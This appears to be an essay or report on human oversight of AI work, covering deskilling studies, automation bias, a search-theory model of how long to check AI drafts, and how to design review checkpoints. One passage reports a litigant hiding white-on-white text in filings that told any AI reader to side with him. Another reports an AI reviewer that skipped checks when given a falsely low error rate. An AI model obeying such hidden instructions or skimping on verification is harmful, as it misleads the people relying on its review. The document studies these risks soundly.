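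Outside medicine, researchers at the MIT Media Lab had people judge whether news items were real, first alone and then after discussing them with a chatbot, in three sessions over four weeks. The chatbot helped at the time, but by the end participants were 15% worse at spotting fake news without it than at the start, although about a quarter of them felt they had improved. The study compared participants with their own earlier performance, so harder news items or fading interest could explain some of the decline.

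### Programmers who learned with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people fail to acquire a skill when AI helps them with the task. Their experiment at Anthropic involved 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

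Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, but the paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and diagnosing errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them, so they probably got more practice at debugging. Reviewers of AI-written code need the same skill. The gap was smallest on questions about reading code, perhaps because both groups had read a similar amount.

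Shen and Tamkin chose at random which programmers could use the assistant, so they can attribute the lower scores to it. However, the programmers took the quiz right after the tasks, so it couldn't measure later changes. Those who had the assistant might have caught up after a month of using Trio at work, or fallen further behind.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Senior staff who use AI to get through an unfamiliar task may therefore learn less about it too.

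Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four programmers had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only conceptual questions, fixed their own errors, and averaged 65%, about as well as the programmers without AI. Two had it generate the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

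Self-selection also complicates the findings of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, but people who are struggling have more reason to ask, so the help may not be the cause.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users improved more slowly when their practice records had a pattern that the study associates with AI use, except for users linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. The study suggests that qualifying for these competitions, which prohibit AI, screens out people who use AI in place of practice and admits those who use it to get more out of practice. But the study is observational, and elite competitors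 differ from other users in many ways.

AI may even help some trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference. Still, the type of help plausibly matters. A box around a polyp may teach a trainee what polyps look like, whereas a finished program from AI leaves the programmer little to work out.

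### Skill that people have but do not use

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes and gave some of them AI recommendations, whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on the resumes and were less likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. They are very unlikely to have lost the skill of judging applicants over 44 resumes, so the most likely explanation is that they stopped trying as hard.

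Reliance can also grow with use, which one-off experiments on automation bias can't detect. In Spatola's experiments, people came to rely more on assistants that gave direct answers than on ones that supported their own deliberation. When the assistant later gave wrong guidance, the people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola's article for policymakers gives the direction of these effects but no figures. It describes direct answers only as "associated with" greater reliance, so it's unclear how much of the reliance they caused.

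Both sets of experiments suggest that an assistant can be good enough that people become less careful. A manager who measures only speed in the first few months would probably judge the arrangement a success.

Vigilance can also return quickly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents that sometimes made errors with no visible sign. People caught these silent errors more often right after a visible failure, but the advantage shrank if the agent did one thing correctly in between. This pattern is consistent with people knowing how to check but deciding from moment to moment whether to bother.

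### From writing code to supervising it

Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025 for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*. Ninety-five of them answered both times. In the second survey, 82% of respondents said AI had reduced the time they spent writing code.

The engineers rated how much time they spent on six tasks compared with working without AI, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). Vella and Blincoe compared the average score for designing, writing and restructuring code with the average for reviewing, testing and debugging it. The checking tasks scored higher, and the gap grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points, a statistically significant increase.

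Checking grew as a share of the engineers' work because time spent creating code fell further, not because they spent more hours checking. The average for the checking tasks was still 2.92 in the second survey, just below the point that stood for no change. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it.

The shift matches Bainbridge's description of operators who watch more and do less, but the published results don't show whether the engineers got worse at anything. Vella and Blincoe measured perceptions, and all the engineers already used AI, so there was no comparison group. The share of engineers who ranked whether anyone could maintain the code later as their main concern rose from 3% to 19%.

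Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate only 0–20% of it. They preferred to delegate tasks whose results they could check easily. One security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior might suggest. The engineer said that only someone with experience would have recognized it as a problem.

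Some Anthropic employees worried that they were getting too little practice at their deeper skills, including those needed to critique Claude's code. Others said they had learned faster or had taken on work that used to intimidate them. These are self-reports from people whose employer sells the tool, and they concern models that have since been replaced. But the employees knew the work well, and some of their answers were unflattering.

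Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that expertise still helps when an agent does most of the work. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Novices' sessions reached verified success, which requires firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, while the rate for users rated intermediate or higher was 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

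The analysis compared sessions of similar type and value, but it is still correlational. It measured expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly may have made its user look like a novice.

If the pattern is real, it makes the loss of expertise more serious, because AI has not made expertise unnecessary. The pattern does not show whether these users were gaining or losing expertise. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage data record how people apply the skills they already have, and can't show whether the next generation is developing them. The paper also acknowledges that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

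### Keeping reviewers in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. An office could similarly have analysts build one forecast in ten without AI. This may not be enough, since the doctors in the Polish study kept doing colonoscopies without AI and their detection rate fell anyway. Unaided work may help only if people treat it as practice and someone tells them what they missed.

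A three-month study of chess clubs tested more directly whether limiting help during practice improves learning. Students who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30%, while those who received only controlled, automatic help improved by 64%, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Students overused the tutor even when they understood that it hurt their progress, so a firm can't expect a policy of voluntary restraint to achieve much. Shen and Tamkin had the same problem in their first pilot study, where 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, about 25% still did after explicit warnings.

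Reviewers could also form their own view before they see the machine's. The analyst could write down a rough demand figure before opening the model's forecast, which takes a few minutes and gives them something to compare it with. The evidence for this is promising but limited. Science News' *Is AI bad for critical thinking?* describes a small study in which people who turned to a chatbot after partly working through a problem improved their critical thinking. MIT News reports that in the fake news research, using chatbots that asked guiding questions, rather than ones that gave answers, was associated with better unaided judgment later, although the questions sometimes slowed people down at first.

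Prompts that tell people to stop and think do not reliably replace the skill of checking AI work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts on people writing with AI. Participants were generally worse at judging plans and drafts with planted errors than those without, so many still accepted faulty work.

Firms could also plant errors to train reviewers. Airports do something similar when they project fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and then tell screeners whether they spotted them. The results in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that a visible mistake would sharpen attention, but that firms would have to repeat the exercise often. They would also need a foolproof way to remove the planted errors before the work reached a client. The experiments described so far used planted errors to measure reviewers, and did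 not test whether training on them helps people catch more real errors.

Apprenticeships are harder to study because they take years. Anthropic's staff said they now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues, and one was sad that junior people came by less often. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) argues from interviews that generative AI erodes the path by which junior software engineers become senior ones, though interviews can't measure the size of such a problem.

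A senior colleague could still teach through AI-assisted work by asking the junior to explain it and find its weakest point. The two highest-scoring programmers in the Trio experiment did something similar on their own when they questioned the code they had generated. The answers would also show who understands the work, as with the analyst and the account manager.

All of this requires hours in which nobody expects the employee to produce at the speed AI allows. The programmers in the Trio experiment were told to work as fast as they could, as many employees in effect are. None of these studies varied how much time an employer set aside for learning, so the benefit of doing so is unknown. The lost output is obvious from the first week, and a firm whose reviewers are already overloaded will find it hard to accept. The firm also risks losing a well-trained analyst to a competitor.

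### Which skills can lapse?

Not every lost skill matters. Engineers stopped doing long division by hand when calculators became cheap, and few people think this made their bridges worse. Requiring staff to maintain every skill that AI can replace would waste much of the time AI saves.

The calculator is a good comparison partly because it almost never gets the arithmetic wrong. Most remaining mistakes are the user's, such as a misplaced decimal point, and an engineer with a rough idea of the answer will notice them. Engineers could safely give up long division because they could still estimate. A firm using AI would similarly need to know what errors the system still makes and what a person must know to notice them.

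People can probably let their memory of a programming language's exact syntax lapse. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because an AI query or a web search can easily fix a syntax error. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations reached verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in software. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must follow to reconcile the books, and catches the month-end case it gets wrong.

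But the accountant can check only what an accountant knows. If the script also left the payroll file open to anyone on the network, the totals would still be right and the tests would still pass. Someone would need a security engineer's experience to notice the problem.

It is also hard to drop a task and keep the judgment that comes from doing it. The programmers without AI seem to have learned to debug because they wrote code that failed. The partner at the consulting firm learned what a believable forecast looks like by building forecasts, though they no longer need to build them. It may still be worth paying people to write code or build forecasts by hand as training, even if the output alone no longer justifies the expense.

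Before a firm stops teaching analysts to build forecasts by hand, it could test whether they need that skill to check the model's work. It could have some new analysts build forecasts by hand for six months while others only review the model's, then give both groups the same drafts with known errors. If both groups find the same errors, the firm can safely stop teaching the skill.

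## How much checking is worth its cost?

An analyst who has kept the skill to check a forecast still has to decide how long to spend checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two analysts who each have AI draft a one-page brief with figures from three companies' financial filings. Writing the brief by hand would take 90 minutes. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes. The second analyst's timesheet shows 28 fewer minutes, but someone will have to deal with the two wrong figures later, and that time will go on a different timesheet.

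Lijo, an independent researcher who also works on an AI software product, uses search theory to calculate how long a check should take. The theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy, deals with how much effort to spend looking for something that may not be there. Reviewers face the same question when they check work for errors.

### When another minute of checking pays

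Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a reviewer checks it for *V* minutes. If there is an error, the chance of finding it in that time is

1 − exp(−*V*/κ),

where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5, the reviewer finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. Each further minute finds the same share of whatever is left, so checking gets less and less productive.

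An error that the reviewer finds costs *R* minutes to repair. An error that gets past the check and reaches the people who use the work, known as an escaped defect, costs *c* minutes to deal with later. Leaving aside the time it takes to instruct the AI and wait for the draft, the expected cost per draft is

*V* + *q*[(1 − exp(−*V*/κ))*R* + exp(−*V*/κ)*c*].

Another minute of checking adds one minute to this total. It also gives the reviewer a small chance of turning an escaped defect into a repair, which saves *c* − *R* minutes. At the point where the reviewer has already checked for *V* minutes, the expected saving per extra minute is

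*q*(*c* − *R*)exp(−*V*/κ)/κ.

The reviewer should carry on until this saving has fallen to one minute. Setting the expression equal to 1 and solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

*V*\* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

The threshold *q*† is the AI error rate below which even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves.

In Lijo's main example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so an error that gets through takes ten hours to put right. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI makes an error in 10% of its drafts, the best checking time is about 12 minutes per draft. Sending the drafts out unchecked would lead to an average of 60 minutes of later work per draft. With the 12-minute check, the average falls to about 18 minutes, including the check, the repairs and the time spent on the few errors that still get through.

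These values are only illustrative. A bad warehouse lease would cost far more than ten hours of anyone's time, and a typo in an internal memo might cost nothing.

### Better AI makes the work faster before it makes it cleaner

After the best checking time, the share of drafts that still contain an error is *q* × exp(−*V*\*/κ), which equals *q*† and so does not depend on the AI's own error rate. The table applies the formulas to several error rates (author's calculation, with Lijo's values).

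| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped defect | Expected cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 25.8 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% | 11.6 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 3.0 minutes |

Suppose a firm replaces an AI system that makes errors in 10% of drafts with one that makes them in 1%. Its reviewers sensibly check less, which saves the firm a lot of time but exactly cancels the improvement in the drafts, so clients find as many mistakes as before. Clients find fewer mistakes only once the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%. At that point the reviewers stop checking, and every further drop in the AI's error rate reduces the mistakes clients find.

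A firm that wants fewer escaped defects before then can make errors easier to find. If the AI linked each figure to its source and this halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the best check of a draft with a 10% error rate would take about 8 minutes instead of 12, and only 0.42% of drafts would go out with an error. This fits the earlier finding that people defer more to output that is hard to verify. Nobody has yet tested with human reviewers whether escaped defects stay level as AI improves.

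### How much time is left after review?

GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks that professionals in 44 occupations do at work. When it came out in September 2025, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models could complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than people. That comparison counts only the time a model takes to generate its answer.

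Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, also estimated the saving when an expert reviews the answer. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. In one scenario, the expert asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is then

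generation time + review time + (1 − *w*) × time to do the task by hand,

where *w* is the share of tasks on which expert graders preferred the model's work. For GPT-5, *w* was 39% and generation took about 4.5 minutes. The total comes to about 360 minutes, so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If the expert can keep asking the model until it gives an acceptable answer, the figure rises to 1.39. The older GPT-4o won so rarely that trying it first made experts slower.

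Redoing every rejected draft from scratch is a pessimistic assumption. When other experts rated the work on which GPT-5 had lost to the human version, they most often called it acceptable but weaker, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Lijo therefore treats 1.12 as the lower limit for GPT-5. The upper limit is 3.56, which assumes that every draft needs a review but no fixing.

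Newer models win much more often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports a rate of 84.9%, counting ties. With the same review time, the one-try formula gives a speedup of about 2.0 to 2.3 (author's calculation). The lower figure allows for slower generation, since The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that GPT-5.2 was only about eleven times as fast as experts. At either speedup, review takes up more than half of the time the task still requires. Even a perfect model that answered instantly could not raise the speedup above 3.7 if an expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing every answer.

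A review in an office may not take 109 minutes. Graders took that long when they first compared deliverables for a task, and a manager who knows the client might need less time. The calculation also leaves out the time firms already spend reviewing human work, which makes AI look worse than it should.

Other omissions make AI look better. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's failures classed the failure as catastrophic. They also assume that the reviewer always judges correctly, although two experts agreed on which deliverable was better only 71% of the time. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has since moved to a version of the benchmark with longer projects. Those presumably take longer to review.

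### The cost of trusting AI too much

The best checking time depends on what the reviewer believes about the AI's error rate. Suppose the AI makes errors in 10% of drafts but the reviewer thinks it makes them in only 1%. The reviewer will then check each draft for less than a minute instead of 12 minutes. This saves about 12 minutes per draft, including the time the reviewer no longer spends on repairs.

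However, 8.5% of drafts now go out with an error instead of 0.85%. At 600 minutes each, the extra errors cost about 46 minutes per draft. After subtracting the 12 minutes saved, the reviewer's excessive trust has lost 33.5 minutes on every draft. For a reviewer who overestimates reliability by a factor of *m* but still does some checking, Lijo shows that the loss is

κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

Overestimating the AI's error rate does much less harm than underestimating it. A reviewer who thinks the AI makes errors ten times more often than it does wastes only about 7 minutes per draft. Someone who doesn't know the error rate should therefore lean toward a high estimate.

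Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer. One Claude model checked briefs that another had drafted using figures from company filings, all filed after the models' training data was collected. The reviewer could look up any of nine lines in the filings. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each defect it let through as ten hours. In one part of the experiment, Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the 40 drafts.

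When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3% instead, the AI reviewer looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of later trouble. A warning to treat the 3% rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified but still checked nothing.

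The AI reviewer almost always checked either every line or none, whereas the formula predicts a gradual increase in checking. The experiment also tested only one reviewing model, which had the costs written into its instructions, so it doesn't show how people would behave.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment in which consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle badly. Lijo reanalyzed the published figures. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right. AI therefore saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred consultants. This works out to about 47 minutes saved for each additional wrong answer, so AI was worth using on this problem only if a wrong answer took less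 time than that to correct.

The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much. Or they may have sensibly decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, since a wrong answer in an experiment has little consequence for the participant. Lijo points out that the published data fit both explanations.

### How many clean audits justify stopping?

A firm can stop checking once the AI's error rate is below *q*†, but it first has to establish what the rate is. If the true rate were *q*†, the chance of finding no errors in *k* audited drafts would be (1 − *q*†)^*k*. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the firm needs enough error-free audits to bring this chance down to 5%. This takes roughly 3/*q*† audits. For a threshold of 0.85%, the exact number is 352. If one of the audited drafts contains an error, the number rises to about 560 (author's calculation).

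These audits must also be more thorough than ordinary checks. By the search formula, a 12-minute check misses about 8% of errors, so a draft that passes it may still be wrong. A half-hour audit would miss only about one error in 400, but 352 audits would occupy one person for more than a month. That is manageable for a company that produces 200 similar drafts a day, but a consulting firm that writes ten warehouse forecasts a year would need 35 years to produce enough forecasts to audit.

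A clean run also covers only the kind of task the firm audited, and arguably only the version of the AI that did it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four weeks after GPT-5.1. Few firms could finish their audits in that time, so most would have to assume that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one.

When errors cost less or checking takes longer, the firm needs fewer audits. The instructions in Lijo's experiment put a full check at 27 minutes, so checking was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. About 67 audits that found no errors would establish that the rate was lower. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison, the AI reviewer checked every line of 20 of that model's drafts and corrected nothing, and using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger one write the brief alone. This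 supports the critics who say that review can be pure waste, but Lijo could tell that this review was wasted only because he had an independent record of the right figures.

### One reviewer and 200 drafts a day

The formulas so far apply when the reviewer can spend as long on a draft as it deserves, but most reviewers can't. The following example is an author's calculation that uses the same values and assumes someone else makes the repairs.

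An AI system produces 200 drafts a day, and 10% of them contain an error. One person reviews them all in 360 minutes a day, or 1.8 minutes per draft, and finds 30% of the errors, so about 14 of the 20 bad drafts go out. With 12.3 minutes per draft, only about 2 would go out, but the firm would need seven reviewers. The six extra reviewers would spend about 35 hours a day and prevent about 120 hours of later trouble, so hiring them would be well worth it if the firm itself would otherwise have to deal with that trouble.

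If the firm won't hire anyone, its reviewer has to choose between a quick look at every draft and a proper check of a few. By the formula, spending 1.8 minutes on every draft catches about six errors a day, while spending 12.3 minutes on each of 29 drafts catches fewer than three. This holds only if the first minute of checking is as productive as any other. If the reviewer needs two minutes just to read the client's instructions, the quick look will catch nothing. And if some drafts are riskier than others, the reviewer should spend more time on those, which is the basis of the risk tiers some companies use.

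Better AI also has a different effect when the reviewer is short of time. If the error rate halves to 5%, a full team of seven reviewers would check less. An overloaded reviewer was already checking too little and will keep spending 1.8 minutes on each draft, so the number of escaped defects also halves, from 14 to 7. A more accurate system therefore reduces escaped defects at firms like this, as long as they don't use it to produce twice as many drafts.

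Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* describes the pressure on expert reviewers in New Zealand, drawing on an industry panel and conversations with organizations. Someone who knows how to prompt an AI system can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on a subject they know little about. An expert then spends hours correcting and rewriting it. The drafter used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but Tate and Yang say these shares have now reversed.

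Some reviewers cope by letting some problems pass. Tate and Yang also report burnout and high turnover among reviewers, and warn that a firm may replace an expert who resigns with a junior colleague who trusts the AI more and signs off faster. In the formula, the new reviewer takes longer to find an error and expects fewer errors, and both lead to less checking when time is short. A senior manager at a multinational told the researchers that the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. The article is a commentary, not a systematic study, so it can't show how common these problems are.

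### When the assumptions fail

Lijo's formulas assume that each draft contains at most one error that matters. Real drafts often contain several, as Deloitte's report did, and finding one is a good reason to look for more. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer sets aside a fixed time and uses all of it. If reviewers instead stop at the first error they find, the escape rate is no longer quite constant. It rises from 0.60% when the AI makes errors in 30% of drafts to 0.84% when it makes them in 2%, so slightly more errors would get through with a more accurate AI.

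The assumption about steady search matters more. A reviewer checking figures against a table may well find errors at a steady rate, but can also reach the end of the figures. In the experiment with the AI reviewer, nine lookups revealed every planted error, so no further checking was needed. Missing content is harder to find, because a reviewer who doesn't know that a rival is building a depot next door won't discover it by reading the report for another 20 minutes. Lijo tried other patterns of search and found that the best checking time no longer followed the formula. The conclusion about excessive trust held up better, because believing in a lower error rate never leads a sensible reviewer to check more, whatever the pattern of search.

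The formulas also leave out the risk that reviewers will change correct answers to wrong ones. The medical experiments showed that such changes can cancel the benefit of review. Including this risk would raise the threshold for checking above 0.85%.

Errors in different drafts may not be independent. The AI might take an outdated fuel price from one source and use it in 40 reports. A single good check could fix them all, but if the reviewer misses the error, 40 clients get a wrong report on the same day. For the same reason, auditing 352 drafts for one client would provide much weaker evidence than auditing 352 drafts for different clients.

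A firm rarely knows κ or *c*, but the best checking time isn't very sensitive to *c*. If *c* is 6,000 minutes per escaped defect instead of 600, a draft with a 10% error rate should get about 24 minutes of checking instead of 12. But the number of clean audits needed before checking can stop rises from 352 to almost 3,600 (author's calculations). A rough estimate of *c* is therefore good enough for deciding how long to check a draft, but not for deciding to stop checking altogether.

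Firms could at least measure how long people spend checking and how many errors get through, though they shouldn't rely on staff's own estimates. Lijo notes that in a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, experienced software developers were off by about 40 percentage points when they estimated how much AI had sped them up.

### When someone else pays for the error

A reviewer can know the AI's exact error rate and still check too little, because the firm may count only its own share of the cost of an escaped defect. The formula counts the whole cost. If the consulting firm bears a tenth of it and the wholesaler bears the rest, the firm will act as if *c* were 60 minutes. The threshold for checking then rises from 0.85% to 10%. The table shows the result for an AI system that makes errors in 10% of drafts (author's calculation, with Lijo's other values).

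| Share of the error's cost that the firm bears | Checking time that suits the firm | Drafts with an escaped defect | Cost per draft to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18 minutes |
| 50% | 8.8 minutes | 1.7% | 20 minutes |
| 20% | 3.9 minutes | 4.5% | 32 minutes |
| 10% | none | 10% | 60 minutes |

In the last row, the firm loses 6 minutes per draft if it skips the check and about 14 if it does a 12-minute check. Skipping the check is therefore sensible for the firm, but everyone together loses 42 minutes on each draft.

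Refunds and penalties shift some of the cost back to whoever could have checked, so losing three months of government contracts should encourage more checking than a $1,000 fine. But an employee who takes all the blame for an error, and gets no credit for time saved, will want to check for too long. If an error feels to the employee like a loss of 6,000 minutes when the real loss is 600, the extra checking wastes about 7 minutes per draft. That is much less than the 42 minutes lost in the last row of the table, but a firm with thousands of drafts would notice it.

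The work of checking can also fall on someone else. In software development, a programmer changes a shared program by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that others review before merging it into the code. With AI, pull requests take much less work to write, but a person still has to read them. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries with experience of code review. Of these, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

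In open-ended answers about differences in effort, 55 of 128 respondents described strain or frustration over work that submitters had left for them. One called it unfair if AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers take on when a pull request arrives without a clear purpose, proper tests or anyone to maintain the code.

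The example of the overloaded reviewer shows why this leads to worse checking. Someone who submits a 201st draft takes a little of the reviewer's time from the other 200. About a quarter of the additional defects the reviewer misses will be in other people's drafts (author's calculation), and the submitter has little reason to care about those defects. Rahman and colleagues cite other researchers who compare reviewers' attention to a common resource, such as a pasture that each farmer has a reason to overgraze.

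The survey relies on what reviewers say, and people who are annoyed by AI-written code may have been more willing to answer. Its questions also mentioned "low-effort" AI contributions, which may have encouraged complaints. But data on what reviewers do provides some support. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which Rahman and colleagues cite, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. That is a much smaller difference than ten minutes against an hour, though a round can be any length.

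Many reviewers now make submitters do more of the work before review. In the survey, 66.5% wanted an AI-written pull request to pass automated tests before they would look at it, and 56.9% wanted a clear description of its purpose. Some suggested limiting how many AI-written pull requests one person could have open at once, which would make submitters choose which changes are worth a reviewer's time.

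Such rules can also put off people whose work is worth reading. Another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, covering 294 software projects, estimated that the acceptance rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of the rejected changes were probably careless, but reviewers may not be able to tell those from changes that a newcomer made with AI and checked thoroughly. In the survey, only 12.6% of reviewers would close a newcomer's pull request because it looked like unedited AI output. More than half would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change. Asking takes the reviewer a few minutes, and answering is hard for someone who hasn't read the code.

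## What makes a checkpoint more than a signature?

A reviewer can have plenty of time to review a draft and still approve it without examining the part that is wrong. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, Hopkins argues that "human review" covers at least three separate controls. The reviewer must be able to see what matters, be able to verify what they are asked to trust, and know that the approved version is the one the organization uses. Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and investigations, bases the distinction on recent court cases.

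In one case, a litigant hid tiny white text on a white background in his filings, telling any AI system that read them to agree with him. The trick had no effect because the court wasn't using AI, but a person reading the filings would not have seen the instruction. In another case, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had never worked on them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber. They would probably have learned little by rereading the false transcript more carefully. The third control failed in the Florida case, if the lawyer really did file the wrong draft.

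A checkpoint that provides all three controls has to settle seven matters in advance. The table applies them to the warehouse report.

| | Weak checkpoint | Strong checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| What arrives | The finished report | The report, its source data and a log of what the model did |
| Who examines it | Whoever is free | An analyst who has built demand forecasts |
| Standard | "Check for accuracy" | Every figure has a source, the recommendation survives a lower growth rate, and no major competitor is missing |
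| Evidence | The report's own footnotes | The sales database, and a list of nearby depots that a colleague compiled without the model |
| Possible decisions | Approve or comment | Approve, correct, send back or stop the job |
| Record | A name and a date | The name, the exact version, the checks and the analyst's reasons |
| After a refusal | The analyst argues with the account manager | The report stays blocked until the partner settles the matter, and the new version gets a new check |

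At the weak checkpoint, an employee reads the report, fixes a heading and approves it. The demand figure looks a little high, but the employee can only leave a comment, and the client expects the report by five. A colleague then has the model shorten the summary, and the new version says that the region "will" support a warehouse instead of "could". The firm sends out the revised report under the old approval.

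At the strong checkpoint, the analyst looks for the demand figure in the sales database, can't find it, and sends the report back. The partner has someone rebuild the forecast from the real sales data, and the northern site no longer looks clearly better. On the second pass, the analyst compares the report with the list of depots and notices that the report leaves out a rival next door. When the colleague shortens the summary, the system cancels the approval and the analyst checks the changed paragraphs. These checks take most of a day and could still miss something that appears in neither the report nor the analyst's evidence, such as a planned road closure.

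### Three layers of oversight

An analyst who corrects one invented figure doesn't know whether the model also invented figures in six other clients' reports. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers.

In real-time oversight, a person corrects, blocks or overrides individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people review the system's performance across many tasks, often over days or weeks, and change the system, the task or the organization. In compliance oversight, someone monitors whether the work meets regulations and contracts, and enforces them. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer might notice that accuracy is falling across many scans and retrain the model, and a compliance officer might require retraining based on patient reports.

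Deloitte's Australian report needed more than one layer of review. A reviewer could have corrected every citation, and the firm would still have breached its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

People in each layer monitor the work, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. They also need to pass information to the other layers. If the analyst fixes the demand figure without reporting it, whoever manages the firm's AI tools has no reason to look for the same fault elsewhere. One person can work in several layers, and in a small firm someone will probably have to, but that person may then be judging their own decisions.

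Gaube and colleagues turned this scheme into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down everyone's role showed that two people were formally overseeing the system and that each might leave the job to the other. The exercise was done on paper and didn't test whether organizations that use the template have fewer harmful errors.

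### What overseers actually do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of AI coding agents in July and August 2025. The developers described four kinds of oversight work:

- setting limits beforehand, such as a list of things the agent must never delete
- planning with the agent, often by splitting a job into small parts that they could test separately
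- watching the agent as it worked
- reviewing the result afterwards

The first two happen before there is any output to sign. Developers put effort into them partly because they would rather argue about a design than repair finished code. They rarely watched agents work, probably because they gave the agents small, quick tasks. When an agent went off course, one developer found it easier to restart it with a better prompt than to redirect it.

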